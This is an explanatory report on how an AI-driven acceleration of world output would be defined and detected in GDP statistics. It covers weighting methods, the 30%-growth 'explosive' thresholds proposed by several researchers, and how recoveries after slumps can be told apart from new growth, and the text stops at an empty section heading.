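# How AI-driven acceleration would be defined and detected in world output data

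## What is world output, and how fast does it normally grow?

Gross world product (GWP), or world output, is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. It has risen in almost every year since the Second World War, mostly by 2% to 6%. Some economists and AI researchers expect artificial intelligence to push the rate far above that range, in some forecasts to 30% a year. Anyone looking for such an acceleration will have to use official output statistics, so this section starts with what they count and how they have changed so far.

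World output is built up from each country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services produced inside its borders in a year. A good or service is final if the buyer uses it rather than turning it into something else to sell. A loaf of bread counts, but the flour in it does not count again. Machines and buildings are also final goods, so a data centre adds to GDP in the year a firm builds it. Imports add nothing because another country made them.

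US spending on technology grew strongly in the last quarter of 2025, but because GDP excludes imports, the high import share of that spending offset its effect on US GDP, according to *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), the opening chapter of the April outlook from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The world as a whole has no imports. A chip that is left out of US GDP because it was imported is counted in the GDP of Taiwan or South Korea, so it is still included in GWP, the sum of all countries' GDP.

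The money value of output can rise just because prices rise, so statisticians remove price changes to calculate real growth. If the money value of output rises by 7% in a year in which prices rise by 4%, real growth is 1.07/1.04 − 1, or 2.9%. Growth rates from here on are real.

Output per person is output divided by population, so its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of output minus that of population. The world's population now grows by a little under 1% a year, so when world output grows by 3%, output per person grows by a little over 2%.

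### Adding the countries up

The IMF calculates world growth by averaging countries' real growth rates, weighted by each country's share of world GDP. National statistical offices measure GDP in local currency, so calculating these shares requires converting the figures to a common unit. Two conversion methods are in use.

National outputs can be converted to a common currency at market exchange rates or at purchasing-power-parity (PPP) rates, the rates at which two currencies would buy the same basket of goods at home. The difference is large for poorer countries. A haircut in Mumbai costs a fraction of what it costs in New York, so at market exchange rates it adds only that fraction to world output, though it is much the same haircut. PPP rates correct for this. The World Bank's *Purchasing Power Parities and the Size of World Economies* describes them as price deflators across space, meaning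 that they value every country's output at the same price level.

In the IMF working paper *Aggregation of Economic Indicators Across Countries*, Schulze-Gattas and Gulde (1992) argued that weights meant to reflect shares in real output should be calculated using PPP conversion rates, and that market rates are generally a poor substitute.

The IMF follows that advice for its headline figure, as the question-and-answer page of its *World Economic Outlook (WEO)* explains. The PPP rates come from the International Comparison Program, a worldwide survey of prices whose latest round refers to 2021. The IMF extends them to other years using the ratio of each country's GDP price index to that of the United States. The weights change from year to year as economies grow at different speeds. A second, less prominent series, "World Growth Based on Market Exchange Rates", weights each country by its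 average dollar GDP over three years. The averaging is sensible because a fall in the yen would otherwise cut Japan's weight at once, even if Japan's output had not fallen.

The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects, June 2022* (2022) instead calculates its headline world growth rate using market exchange rates, with weights fixed at average 2010–19 prices. The IMF and World Bank headline rates are therefore different averages, and a gap between them is not evidence that the two institutions disagree about any single country.

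For 2025 the IMF's April 2026 estimates came out as follows.

| Growth in 2025 | PPP weights | Market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Emerging and developing economies | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| World | 3.4% | 2.9% |

Each group's growth rate is nearly the same in both columns, but the groups' weights differ. Emerging and developing economies must make up about 60% of the total for 1.9% and 4.4% to average 3.4%, but only about 42% for 1.9% and 4.3% to average 2.9%. (Both shares are approximate because the published rates are rounded.) According to Callen's *Purchasing Power Parity*, China and India account for much of this difference in weight, since both weigh far more at PPP than at market rates. Both are also growing fast, with April estimates of 5.0% for China and 7.6% for India.

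A difference of half a percentage point between series is trivial next to a forecast of 30% growth, but switching series would account for half of a claimed rise in world growth from 3% to 4%.

The gap can also change sign. If AI raised growth in the advanced economies to 10% and growth elsewhere stayed at its 2025 rate, the weights just derived would give world growth of about 6.6% at PPP and about 7.6% at market exchange rates. An acceleration that began in the rich countries would therefore show up more strongly at market exchange rates, the measure that currently shows slower growth.

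### Growth rates, doubling times and levels

Output that grows at a constant rate g stands at (1 + g)ⁿ times its starting level after n years. It has doubled when (1 + g)ⁿ = 2, and solving for n gives the doubling time:

n = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693.

| Growth per year | Doubling time in years | Level after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.35 |
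| 3% | 23.4 | 1.56 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.18 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.14 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 32,768 |

A common shortcut estimates doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. It works well at 2% or 3% but gives times that are too short at high rates. At 30% it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6, and at 100% it gives 0.7 instead of 1. For output to reach k times its present level in n years, it has to grow by k^(1/n) − 1 a year, so doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year.

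The right-hand column shows how differences in growth rates compound into large differences in the level of output. After 15 years, world output is a third higher with 5% annual growth than with 3%, and more than six times as high with 30% growth as with 15%.

"Growth in 2025" can also refer to different measures. The annual rate compares the whole of 2025 with the whole of 2024, and the IMF put it at 3.4% in April. Comparing only the last quarter of 2025 with the last quarter of 2024 gave 3.3%. The IMF also reported fourth-quarter growth of 3.9% "on an annualized basis", which is growth over the previous quarter, compounded as if it continued for a year; the actual rise in the quarter was just under 1%. All of these figures use PPP weights. At market exchange rates, the fourth-quarter comparison with a year earlier gave 2.7%, so a reader who confuses these measures could put growth in 2025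 anywhere from 2.7% to 3.9%. The quarterly figures also cover only about 90% of world output.

### The record since 1960

The IMF publishes no world figures for years before 1980 because it has trouble verifying them. The usual source for a longer run is the World Bank's annual series at market exchange rates, which gives growth rates from 1961. Growth in that series has averaged about 3.5% a year. It was fastest in 1964, at about 6.5%, and nearly as fast in 1973 and in 2021, when economies reopened after the first year of the pandemic. World output fell only in 2009, by a little more than 1% after the financial crisis, and in 2020, by about 3%.

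Growth in the best and worst years differs by less than ten percentage points, and no year comes near 10% growth. Growth has also slowed, from above 5% a year in the 1960s to closer to 3% since 1980. An acceleration today would therefore be a break from a trend that has, if anything, been downward.

Measured with PPP weights, world growth is higher but follows a similar pattern over time. NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* reports an IMF average of 3.7% for 2000–2019. With these weights, the 2009 drop almost disappears, and output was roughly flat that year because China and India kept growing through the crisis. The IMF treats any year with growth below 2% as a global recession. It counts only four since 1980, the latest two during the financial crisis and COVID-19.

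Output per person in the United States has grown more steadily, by about 2% a year for some 150 years, which multiplies it about nineteen-fold. It fell well below that trend in the Depression of the 1930s and rose above it in the Second World War, but returned to it both times. Electricity, the car and the computer all spread during this period without permanently raising the trend. This per-person figure for one country is not directly comparable with total world growth of 3.5%. But subtracting population growth, which averaged about 1.5% a year after 1960, brings the world figure to slightly under 2% per person as well. Over the longer run, going back before 1950, world growth has been far from steady.

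### Where things stood in October 2026

The latest edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, published on 13 October 2026, puts PPP-weighted world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and projects 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to the Associated Press article *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026). The 2025 figure is 0.1 percentage points higher than in the April table, as all such statistics are subject to revision.

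This growth is ordinary by the standard of the last half-century and slightly below the 2000–2019 average. The IMF's forecasts for 2026 stayed within a range of 0.3 percentage points over the year. The forecast was 3.3% in January and fell to 3.1% in April, after war broke out in the Middle East at the end of February and closed the Strait of Hormuz. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) lowered it to 3.0%. The October forecast returned to 3.1%, although by then the IMF was assuming an oil price nearly 41% higher than in 2025.

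Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) lists the October projections for the Gulf, including contractions of 16.7% in Kuwait and 16% in Iraq. But a country that makes up 0.3% of the world economy can lose a sixth of its output in a year and lower world growth by only about 0.05 percentage points, which faster growth elsewhere easily offsets. The same article credits strong AI investment with much of the offset to the energy shock in 2026.

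In the worst case that the IMF modelled in April, which it classes as severe, oil prices are twice their earlier path through 2027 and credit tightens. This scenario lowers world growth in 2026 by 1.3 percentage points. By comparison, the forecasts of AI-driven growth considered in this report are for an increase of up to 27 points, lasting for years.

### Why anyone expects a break

A society can save part of its output to build more machines, but it cannot build more workers in the same way. When machines multiply faster than workers, each extra machine adds less output, and growth settles at the rate that population and new technology allow. If AI systems could do most of the work that people now do, this limit would loosen. Computers and robots would serve as labour, and the output they produced could buy more of them. Many economists doubt that this loop would run freely, since energy,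 materials or the tasks that still need a person might limit it. Those who expect it to run freely often put the resulting growth at 30% a year, ten times the present rate.

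## What rate of growth would count as explosive?

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as growth in gross world product (GWP) of more than 30% a year. Later writers have mostly kept this threshold but apply it differently. Some count a single fast year, while others require a lasting change. Most count only growth that actually happens, but one well-known definition includes growth that AI could cause if people used it fully. The same forecast can therefore be right under one definition and wrong under another.

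### The definitions in use

Davidson was writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know how large AI's effects on society might be and how soon they might come. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, so 30% is ten times the usual rate. Davidson's shorter companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), gives examples of what growth at that rate would mean. Electrification took Britain and the United States about 70 years, from 1880 to 1950, and would have taken seven at ten times the speed. It took 38 years to get from the first commercial mobile phone to 3.5 billion smartphone users, and that would have taken four.

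Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had already used a tenfold standard in a draft report on when "transformative AI" would arrive. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) quotes her definition as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra described a world economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25, which works out to growth of 32% a year instead of 2.8%. Davidson gives her figure as roughly 20–30%.

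Cotra defined AI by its effect, which had to be as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. She wanted to avoid arguments over whether AI would be one program or many, or whether it could have feelings. She conceded that the definition isn't concrete, since it leaves open what the software would look like or do.

The most careful wording comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They call growth explosive when real GWP in a year reaches a level "exceeding 130% of its maximum value over all previous years". If Yₜ is real GWP in year t, the condition is:

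Yₜ > 1.3 × (the highest Y in any year before t)

If output has never fallen, the previous year is also the peak, so the condition is the same as annual growth above 30%. The two differ only after a fall. Erdil and Besiroglu chose the peak as the baseline so that a quick recovery from a crash would not count as explosive growth.

They also require the figures to come from statistical agencies working in conditions at least as good as those in today's frontier economies, the countries with the highest incomes and most advanced technology. Among other things, the agencies must include new kinds of product and collect data often enough. This is sensible because an economy growing at 30% might change too fast for its statisticians to follow. But it means that a published figure may not settle whether growth was explosive. If overstretched agencies reported growth of 15%, someone could still argue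 that well-equipped ones would have found 35%.

In a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu justified the factor of ten on the grounds that the Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate about tenfold or slightly more. Academic economists have used the same factor. *Hardware and software* (2024), a paper on automation and US growth, predicts an "order-of-magnitude acceleration", meaning a factor of ten, if AI fully automates production.

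Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a growth test in 2018 to separate a gradual speed-up, or "slow takeoff", from an abrupt one. In a slow takeoff, according to the wording Kokotajlo quotes in a historical check of the idea for the research group AI Impacts, there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before output first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes average growth of 18.9% a year. Observers could identify a slow takeoff as soon as a four-year doubling was complete, but they could identify an abrupt one only once a one-year doubling had come first.

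*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that steady progress in AI could still fail this test. It divides the world economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part grows quickly from a small base, it has little effect on total output until it is about to overtake the rest.

Suppose the AI part of the economy starts at a thousandth of world output and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. World output grows by 3.4%, 4.9%, 12%, 44% and 145% in the first five years. It rises by only 75% over the first four years and then more than doubles in the fifth, so this counts as an abrupt takeoff, although the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. If the AI part tripled each year instead, world output would double within four years before it doubled within one, and the takeoff would count as slow.

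"Double-digit growth" has no agreed definition, though read literally it means 10% a year or more. World growth has been far below that in every year since 1960, but China's economy often grew that fast between 1980 and 2010, so the phrase means little unless the speaker names the economy.

| Test | Growth required | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Double-digit growth | 10% a year | 7.3 years |
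| Christiano, four-year doubling | 18.9% a year on average | 4 years |
| Davidson | Above 30% a year | 2.6 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | More than 30% above the previous peak | 2.6 years |
| Cotra, in the interview | 32% a year | 2.5 years |
| Christiano, one-year doubling | 100% in a year | 1 year |

### What the number leaves open

If explosive growth means ten times the usual rate, the threshold depends on which rate is treated as usual. In 2025 advanced economies grew 1.9% and the world economy grew 3.5%, so the threshold would be 19% or 35%. Davidson starts from world growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu start from growth in frontier economies, but all three arrive at 30% because they take the starting rate to be about 3%. The host of Hear This Idea uses the term more loosely, introducing explosive growth as a tenfold increase and then describing a world economy that doubles every five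 years or less, which requires only about 15% annual growth.

All of these definitions use total output, not output per person. Davidson uses total output because that is what he is trying to forecast. At 30% growth the choice hardly matters, because with population growing by 0.9% a year, output per person would still grow by nearly 29%. It matters more at lower rates. In the 1960s the world's population grew by about 2% a year, so 5% growth in total output meant about 3% per person. Today it would mean about 4% per person.

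Definitions also differ on how long the growth has to last. Erdil and Besiroglu require only a single year. One of their arguments for explosive growth is that rapid automation could produce a large but possibly temporary surge in output, which their definition would count. Others have a longer period in mind, including the host of Hear This Idea, who speaks of a sustained one.

Because of this difference, a world can meet the definition yet grow less over a decade than one that doesn't. If output jumps by 35% in one year and then grows by 3% a year for nine years, it meets the definition and ends up 76% higher. Growth of 8% a year over the same ten years never meets the definition, but it leaves output 116% higher.

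Economists also use "explosive" in a different sense, for growth whose rate keeps rising without limit. Erdil and Besiroglu mention this usage when describing Trammell and Korinek's review of growth models. In that sense, steady growth of 30% a year is not explosive, while a rise from 3% to 4% to 5% might be the start of an explosion. Here "explosive" has its more common meaning of growth at around ten times today's rate, whether or not the rate keeps rising.

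Cotra's definition, unlike the others, does not require the growth to happen. She described to Filan a system that would double the economy within a couple of years "if you dropped it into the world today". If regulators kept that system off the market, or firms were slow to adopt it, transformative AI in her sense would exist while world output continued to grow at 3%.

Transformative AI in Cotra's sense might even reduce output at first. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett quotes the economists Aghion and Howitt, who write that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can do this because the economy needs costly restructuring to use them. Ordinary growth figures therefore do not rule out that such AI already exists.

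### One fast country in a slow world

AI might speed up growth in one country well before the rest. The United States produces about 15% of world output at PPP and about 26% at market exchange rates. If its economy grew by 15% in a year and the rest of the world by 3%, world growth would be:

- at PPP, 0.15 × 15% + 0.85 × 3% = 4.8%
- at market exchange rates, 0.26 × 15% + 0.74 × 3% = 6.1%

Even the higher figure is below the world growth rate of 6.5% in 1964. An American boom unprecedented in peacetime would therefore leave world growth within its normal post-war range, and anyone watching only the world total could miss it.

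US output would have to grow by about 183% in a year at PPP, or about 107% at market exchange rates, to raise world growth to 30% if the rest of the world still grew at 3%. A 30% threshold for world growth therefore also requires fast growth to spread to many countries, or one country to grow fast for long enough to dominate world output.

The second route is slow. If the US grew at 15% a year and the rest of the world at 3%, with relative prices unchanged, the US share of world output would reach about 35% at PPP and 51% at market exchange rates after ten years. World growth in the following year would be about 7.2% at PPP or 9.2% at market exchange rates, still less than a third of the explosive rate.

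### Countries that have already passed 30%

An acceleration would show up sooner if the threshold were set for a single country rather than the world. But single countries have grown by more than 30% a year without AI, so growth that fast in one country could have another cause.

Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, began producing offshore oil in December 2019. According to World Bank data, its real output grew about 43% in 2020, 20% in 2021, 63% in 2022 and 34% in 2023. It grew more than 40% again in 2024, for a roughly fivefold rise over the five years. Equatorial Guinea, another small country that found oil, more than doubled its output in 1997 alone.

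Guyana would pass almost any test in this section if the test applied to countries. Its output was well above every previous peak and the growth lasted for years, so neither a peak clause nor a duration rule would exclude it. Its output even doubled over four years without doubling in any single year. Guyana is irrelevant to a test of world output because its economy is so small. One group of oil fields can transform an economy of that size, but even in 2022 Guyana's boom added no more than about a hundredth of a percentage point to world growth.

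A national threshold therefore has to specify a large economy or set a minimum size. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from a US think tank, calls a doubling every two to three years unprecedented even for developing countries that are catching up. That description is fair for large countries but not for Guyana.

A large economy can also cross a growth threshold without AI. US output grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943, as the country mobilised for war, which exceeds the 15% threshold for US growth used in some public bets.

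### The case for a lower threshold

World output growth of 30% in a year would be more than four times the fastest since 1960. No boom, reopening or data revision in that period has produced anything close to it. If competent agencies reported 30% growth above the previous peak, few people would doubt that something extraordinary had happened.

A threshold this safe also misses a great deal. Growth of 8% a year for 15 years would more than triple world output, yet it would not count as explosive. World growth at any rate from 6% to 10%, sustained for several years, would be new in the post-war record and would change living standards enormously, but a forecaster who looked only for 30% growth would miss it.

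Davidson's discussion has the same gap. He contrasts explosive growth with a "standard story", in which growth might slow down or rise to about 4%. World growth of 8% fits neither the standard story nor explosive growth. It would also have surprised the economists in the survey he cites, all of whom were at least 90% sure that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100.

Some forecasts fall in this gap. The Foundation for American Innovation essay forecasts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but that growth will probably never reach a sustained 30%. If 30% is the only threshold, this forecast gets the same score as a forecast of no change, so that threshold alone seems a poor way to judge which was right.

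A lower threshold could also give earlier warning. Kokotajlo suggests 9% a year or more as the point at which growth would be noticeably higher than now. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* imagines US output doubling in 15 years (4.7% annual growth) and then again in seven (10.4%), and says an observer would first suspect a new era of growth at the end of the second doubling. How much earlier the warning comes depends on the growth path. In the fivefold example above, world growth passes 10% only one year before it passes 30%.

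The main argument against lower thresholds is that ordinary events can push growth above them. A rule that required only one year of world growth above 6% would have given three false alarms since 1960, most recently in 2021, when economies reopened after pandemic lockdowns.

Faster catch-up by poorer countries could have the same effect. If all emerging and developing economies grew by 8% a year while advanced economies stayed at 1.9%, world growth at PPP would be about 5.6%, close to the threshold with no contribution from AI. Catch-up growth is much less likely to reach a 10% threshold. Even if every emerging economy grew by 15%, faster than China in almost any year of its boom, world growth would be only about 9.8%.

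Lower thresholds also do less to settle the argument about causes, because both sides could cite the same growth as evidence. A year of 7% growth might be an early stage of the feedback loop that those who predict 30% expect. It might equally be a temporary speed-up from a useful new technology, as predicted in the Foundation for American Innovation essay.

Kokotajlo goes further and objects to any growth threshold. He is concerned with the point at which people can no longer reduce the risks from AI, which he thinks could easily come before output accelerates. He compares this with European expansion. European powers dominated the world's oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but on his reading world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. This is a good reason not to use growth as an alarm for AI risk, but it does not affect the use of output figures to judge whether growth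 has accelerated.

Requiring fast growth to last removes most of the false alarms at lower rates. World growth averaged somewhat above 5% a year in the 1960s, so a five-year average above 6% would be new, and one above 10% would be very hard to explain by catch-up growth alone. But a world on Christiano's slow path could double its output before five years of data were available.

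## How can new growth be told from recovery after a slump?

World output grew by 6.5% in 2021, close to the fastest rate since 1960, but nearly half of that growth only replaced what the world had lost in 2020. A test based on a single year's growth can easily misclassify such a rebound as an acceleration. The simplest remedy is to compare output with its earlier peak instead of with the year before. This removes most of the false alarms that slumps cause, though it can still fail after a very long slump.

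### The base effect

Year-on-year growth measures the change in output relative to last year's output, the base. If a slump made that base unusually low, an ordinary level of output this year will look like fast growth. Statisticians call this the base effect.

The growth needed for recovery is always larger than the fall. If output falls by a fraction d, it stands at 1 − d of its old level, and returning to that level takes growth of:

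d / (1 − d)

Reversing a 10% fall in output takes 11% growth, reversing a 25% fall takes 33%, and reversing a 50% fall takes 100%. Output must first fall by 23% for a return to its old level to produce 30% growth. World output hasn't fallen by much more than 3% in any year since 1960, so recovery alone hasn't come near the 30% threshold in that time. A 15% rebound requires a fall of only 13%, which a single country could easily suffer in a war or an oil shock.

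Peak-relative growth uses a different base. If Yₜ is real output in year t:

peak-relative growth = Yₜ / (the highest Y in any year before t) − 1

Erdil and Besiroglu's definition requires this quantity to exceed 30%. Three paths from a peak of 100 show how it works.

| Path of output | Year-on-year growth in the last year | Peak-relative growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 75, 100 | 33% | 0% |
| 100, 90, 117 | 30% | 17% |
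| 100, 130 | 30% | 30% |

On the first path, the economy ends where it began, and the 33% growth comes entirely from measuring against a low base. On the second, output rises by 27 points in the last year, of which 10 restore the loss and 17 are new. The third path has no slump, so the two measures agree.

Peak-relative growth can never be higher than year-on-year growth, because the highest earlier output is always at least as high as last year's. Switching to peak-relative growth can therefore only remove alarms.

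Base effects are larger in quarterly figures, especially annualised ones. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis reported that American output grew at an annualised rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, as the economy rebounded from the first lockdowns. Output was still below its level at the end of 2019.

### Rebounds in the record

The pandemic produced a slump and a rebound almost everywhere at once. The table combines the IMF's figures for the world and the advanced economies with the IMF (2026) figures for emerging economies. The last column compounds the growth rates for 2020 and 2021 to give the peak-relative growth of 2021, since 2019 was the earlier peak in each case.

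| | 2020 | 2021 | 2021 output against 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | −3.9% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Emerging and developing economies | −1.8% | 7.0% | 5.1% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −6.9% | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| World, market exchange rates | −3.0% | 6.5% | 3.3% |

Latin America grew faster than the advanced economies in 2021 but ended the year with almost the same output as in 2019. World output grew 3.3% over the two years, or about 1.6% a year, which is slower than in any normal period. Using peak-relative growth would therefore have prevented the false alarm that a 6% threshold gave in 2021. Revisions don't affect that result, as the IMF (2025) still put 2021 growth at 6.4% in October 2025.

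Wars produce much larger swings. In World Bank data, Libya's output fell by about 50% in 2011, during the civil war that overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and rose by about 87% in 2012 as oil exports resumed. Few countries have recorded a growth rate that high, yet Libya's output in 2012 was about 7% below its 2010 level. Figures for a country at war are rough, and other editions of the data show even wider swings, but in those editions output in 2012 was also below its 2010 level.

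A rebound can last for years. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Japan's output halved in 1945 and then grew by 7% to 15% every year, but did not pass its 1943 peak until 1953. Germany's output grew by about 18% a year between 1947 and 1950, but in 1950 it was still more than a third below its 1944 level. After 1953, Japan's output grew by about 9% a year for two more decades. Peak-relative growth correctly counts all of that later growth as new, although much of it came from catching up with American technology.

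The next examples may come from the Gulf, which ships most of its oil and gas through the Strait of Hormuz, now closed. EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026) lists the IMF's October projections for the four worst-hit economies. Arab News' *GCC economies show resilience amid conflict disruption* (2026) gives the October projections for the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a bloc of six monarchies that includes Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain but not Iraq.

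| | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 output against 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | −16.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| Qatar | −15.6% | 18.8% | 0.3% |
| Kuwait | −16.7% | 17.1% | −2.5% |
| Bahrain | −11.3% | 13.9% | 1.0% |
| GCC | −4.8% | 9.1% | 3.9% |

Three of the four countries would pass a 15% single-country threshold in 2027 on year-on-year growth, but none would come close if growth were measured from 2025. Iraq's output had already fallen by 0.4% in 2025, according to Shafaq News' *IMF* (2026), so its growth relative to its previous peak would be slightly negative.

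Kuwait's figures are easy to trace to oil wells. Arab News' *Kuwait’s AA- rating holds firm despite oil export disruptions, S&P says* (2026) reports that Kuwait pumped 2.58 million barrels a day just before the war, an average of 989,000 from March to May, and 1.9 million by the end of October. Reopening an existing well can raise output very quickly, but only up to the old level.

These projections assume that the strait starts to reopen in March 2027, and they have already changed a lot. In April the IMF expected Kuwait's economy to shrink by only 0.6% in 2026. Since October it has raised its forecast for Qatar to a contraction of 14.5%, according to Arab News' *IMF raises Qatar’s 2026 GDP forecast, sees 14.5% contraction* (2026). Qatar's own statistics show that output in the second quarter of 2026 was 15.7% lower than a year earlier. If output returned to its 2025 level by the second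 quarter of 2027, Qatar would report year-on-year growth of 18.6% despite producing no more than it did before the war.

The rebound could even show in the world total. The GCC produces about 2% of world output at PPP, and its projected growth rate rises by 13.9 percentage points between 2026 and 2027. That swing would add roughly 0.3 points to world growth, as much as the whole rise from 3.1% to 3.4% that the IMF projects. Changes elsewhere offset one another. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026), for example, gives a forecast of slower growth in China, 4.0% after 4.5%. The effect of the Gulf's rebound would therefore have to be subtracted before crediting AI with slightly faster world growth in 2027.

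### The American war boom

Output can also grow quickly beyond its old peak for reasons unrelated to new technology. US output grew by 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943, according to BEA figures, a rise of 64% in three years. It had passed its 1929 peak in 1936 and was 20% above it in 1940. Each year of the boom therefore started from a new record, so growth measured from the previous peak was the same as year-on-year growth.

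The US wartime boom came from government orders and idle capacity. Unemployment was still above 14% in 1940 and fell below 2% by 1943. Millions of people who had not been looking for work took jobs, factories ran extra shifts, and military spending rose to about two-fifths of output. None of these changes could continue for long, since growth from hiring the unemployed ends once they have jobs. Output fell after the war and in 1947 was 13% below its 1944 level. It did not set a new record until 1951.

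How much of the growth was real is also somewhat uncertain. Much of the extra output was tanks, ships and aircraft bought by a single customer while the government controlled prices, so statisticians had little evidence for separating price changes from quantity changes. But after any plausible correction, the boom would still be new growth rather than recovery. Measuring growth from the previous peak can show that output is new, but identifying the cause requires other evidence, such as who bought the output and whether more people were working.

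### How much lost output comes back

Economists disagree about how large a rebound to expect after a slump. In 1964 Milton Friedman proposed what became known as the plucking model. An article from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) quotes his description of output "bumping along the ceiling of maximum feasible output" until a contraction plucks it down like a taut string. The ceiling rises as the economy's capacity grows. In this model, the further a recession pulls output below the ceiling, the more strongly output rebounds.

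The model makes two testable predictions. A deep contraction should be followed by a large expansion, because there is more lost output to regain. But a large expansion should not make the next contraction deeper, because an expansion only returns output to the ceiling, and how far output then falls depends on the next shock. Friedman found both patterns in US business cycles, and in *The "Plucking Model" of Business Fluctuations Revisited* (1993) he judged that another quarter of a century of evidence supported them.

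Later tests on American data mostly support the plucking model. Kim and Nelson (1999), in *Friedman's Plucking Model of Business Fluctuations*, fitted a statistical model that allowed for both plucks and ordinary swings above and below a trend, and found that plucks described US GDP well. Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson (2019), in *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles*, found that rises in US unemployment were followed by falls of similar size, but the size of a fall did not predict the size of the next rise. Their explanation is that employers are reluctant to cut money wages, so they shed workers when demand drops. Results for other countries are much more mixed.

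Cerra and Saxena (2008) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a wider set of countries. *Growth Dynamics* followed output after financial crises, civil wars and other political crises in high-income, emerging, developing and former communist countries, and estimated how far it stayed below the path it would otherwise have taken. Output partly rebounded after civil wars, but they found no significant rebound after financial crises. Growth resumed from a lower level, and output did not return to its earlier path.

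In *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, Cerra and Saxena (2018) report an average persistent output loss across 190 countries of 5% after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, and 10% after a banking crisis. Using data from 1974 to 2012, Cerra and Saxena (2017) found that recessions of every type are also followed by persistent output losses, on average.

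Teulings and Zubanov criticized this method in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?* They pointed out that the usual way of estimating such paths is very sensitive to mistakes in the assumed model of growth, since an error in the first year feeds into every later one. They instead estimated the loss directly for each year after the crisis, using data from 99 countries from 1974 to 2001. They still found that the average banking crisis cost about 10% of output, with little sign of recovery, so the main result seems solid, at least for banking crises.

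The two bodies of work conflict less than they appear to. Dupraz and colleagues measured unemployment, which can recover fully even if the economy has fewer machines and older methods than it would have had without the slump. Cerra, Hakamada and Lama (2021) found roughly this pattern after 2008, when lower investment was the main reason for the lasting loss of output and of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Recovery also depends on the type of slump. Output can rebound when a lockdown or the closure of a shipping strait ends, because most machines and skills are still intact, whereas a banking crisis reduces firms' investment for years.

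Growth beyond the old peak is still partly recovery if output is catching up to a capacity that kept rising during the slump, but almost all of it is new if the slump's loss is permanent.

### When the old peak is out of date

The peak rule compares output with a fixed level, but an economy's capacity may keep growing during a slump as firms find better methods and the workforce expands. If output then returns to its old trend, it will be above the old peak, and the rule will count the difference as new growth. If the trend grows by g a year, after n years it will be above the peak by a fraction of (1 + g)ⁿ − 1. The table shows how many years the trend takes to rise by various thresholds.

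| Threshold | Years at 2% trend growth | Years at 3% trend growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 15% | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 13.2 | 8.9 |

For the world to pass the 30% threshold in this way, output would have to stay at or below its peak for eight years and then return fully to trend in the ninth. A slower recovery would not pass it, because each year of recovery would set a new peak from which the next year's growth is measured. Suppose output stayed at 100 for eight years and then took three more to catch up with a trend growing by 3% a year. It would reach 138, but its growth over those three years would average only 11.4% a year.

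This seems so unlikely that a 30% rule for world output need not allow for it. World output regained its previous peak within a year after both 2009 and 2020. An eight-year slump would also mean eight years of weak investment, and Cerra and Saxena's results suggest that much of the missing capacity would never have been built. The exception would be an event that stopped production worldwide for most of a decade, left the means of production intact and then ended suddenly, and it is hard to think of one.

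At lower thresholds, and for single countries, recovery from a slump can pass a test that compares output with its previous peak. In the United States in 1941, for example, output was 17.7% above any previous peak, enough to pass a 15% test. But output per person was about 29% higher than in 1929, and twelve years of growth at the long-run American rate of 2% would have raised it by 27%. Almost all of the growth in 1941 therefore returned the economy to its pre-Depression trend. Output did not move far beyond that trend until 1942.

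Recovery can look like new growth even when output hasn't fallen. After a visit to the United Arab Emirates in November, the IMF projected growth of 0.2% in 2026 and 7.3% in 2027 if the disruption ends. Because output would not have fallen in 2026, growth measured from the previous peak would also be 7.3% in 2027. But if the country's trend is 4% a year, two ordinary years would have raised output by 8.2%, while the projection adds up to only 7.5%. All of the apparent acceleration in 2027 would then be recovery from the weak growth in 2026.

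### Adding a second rule

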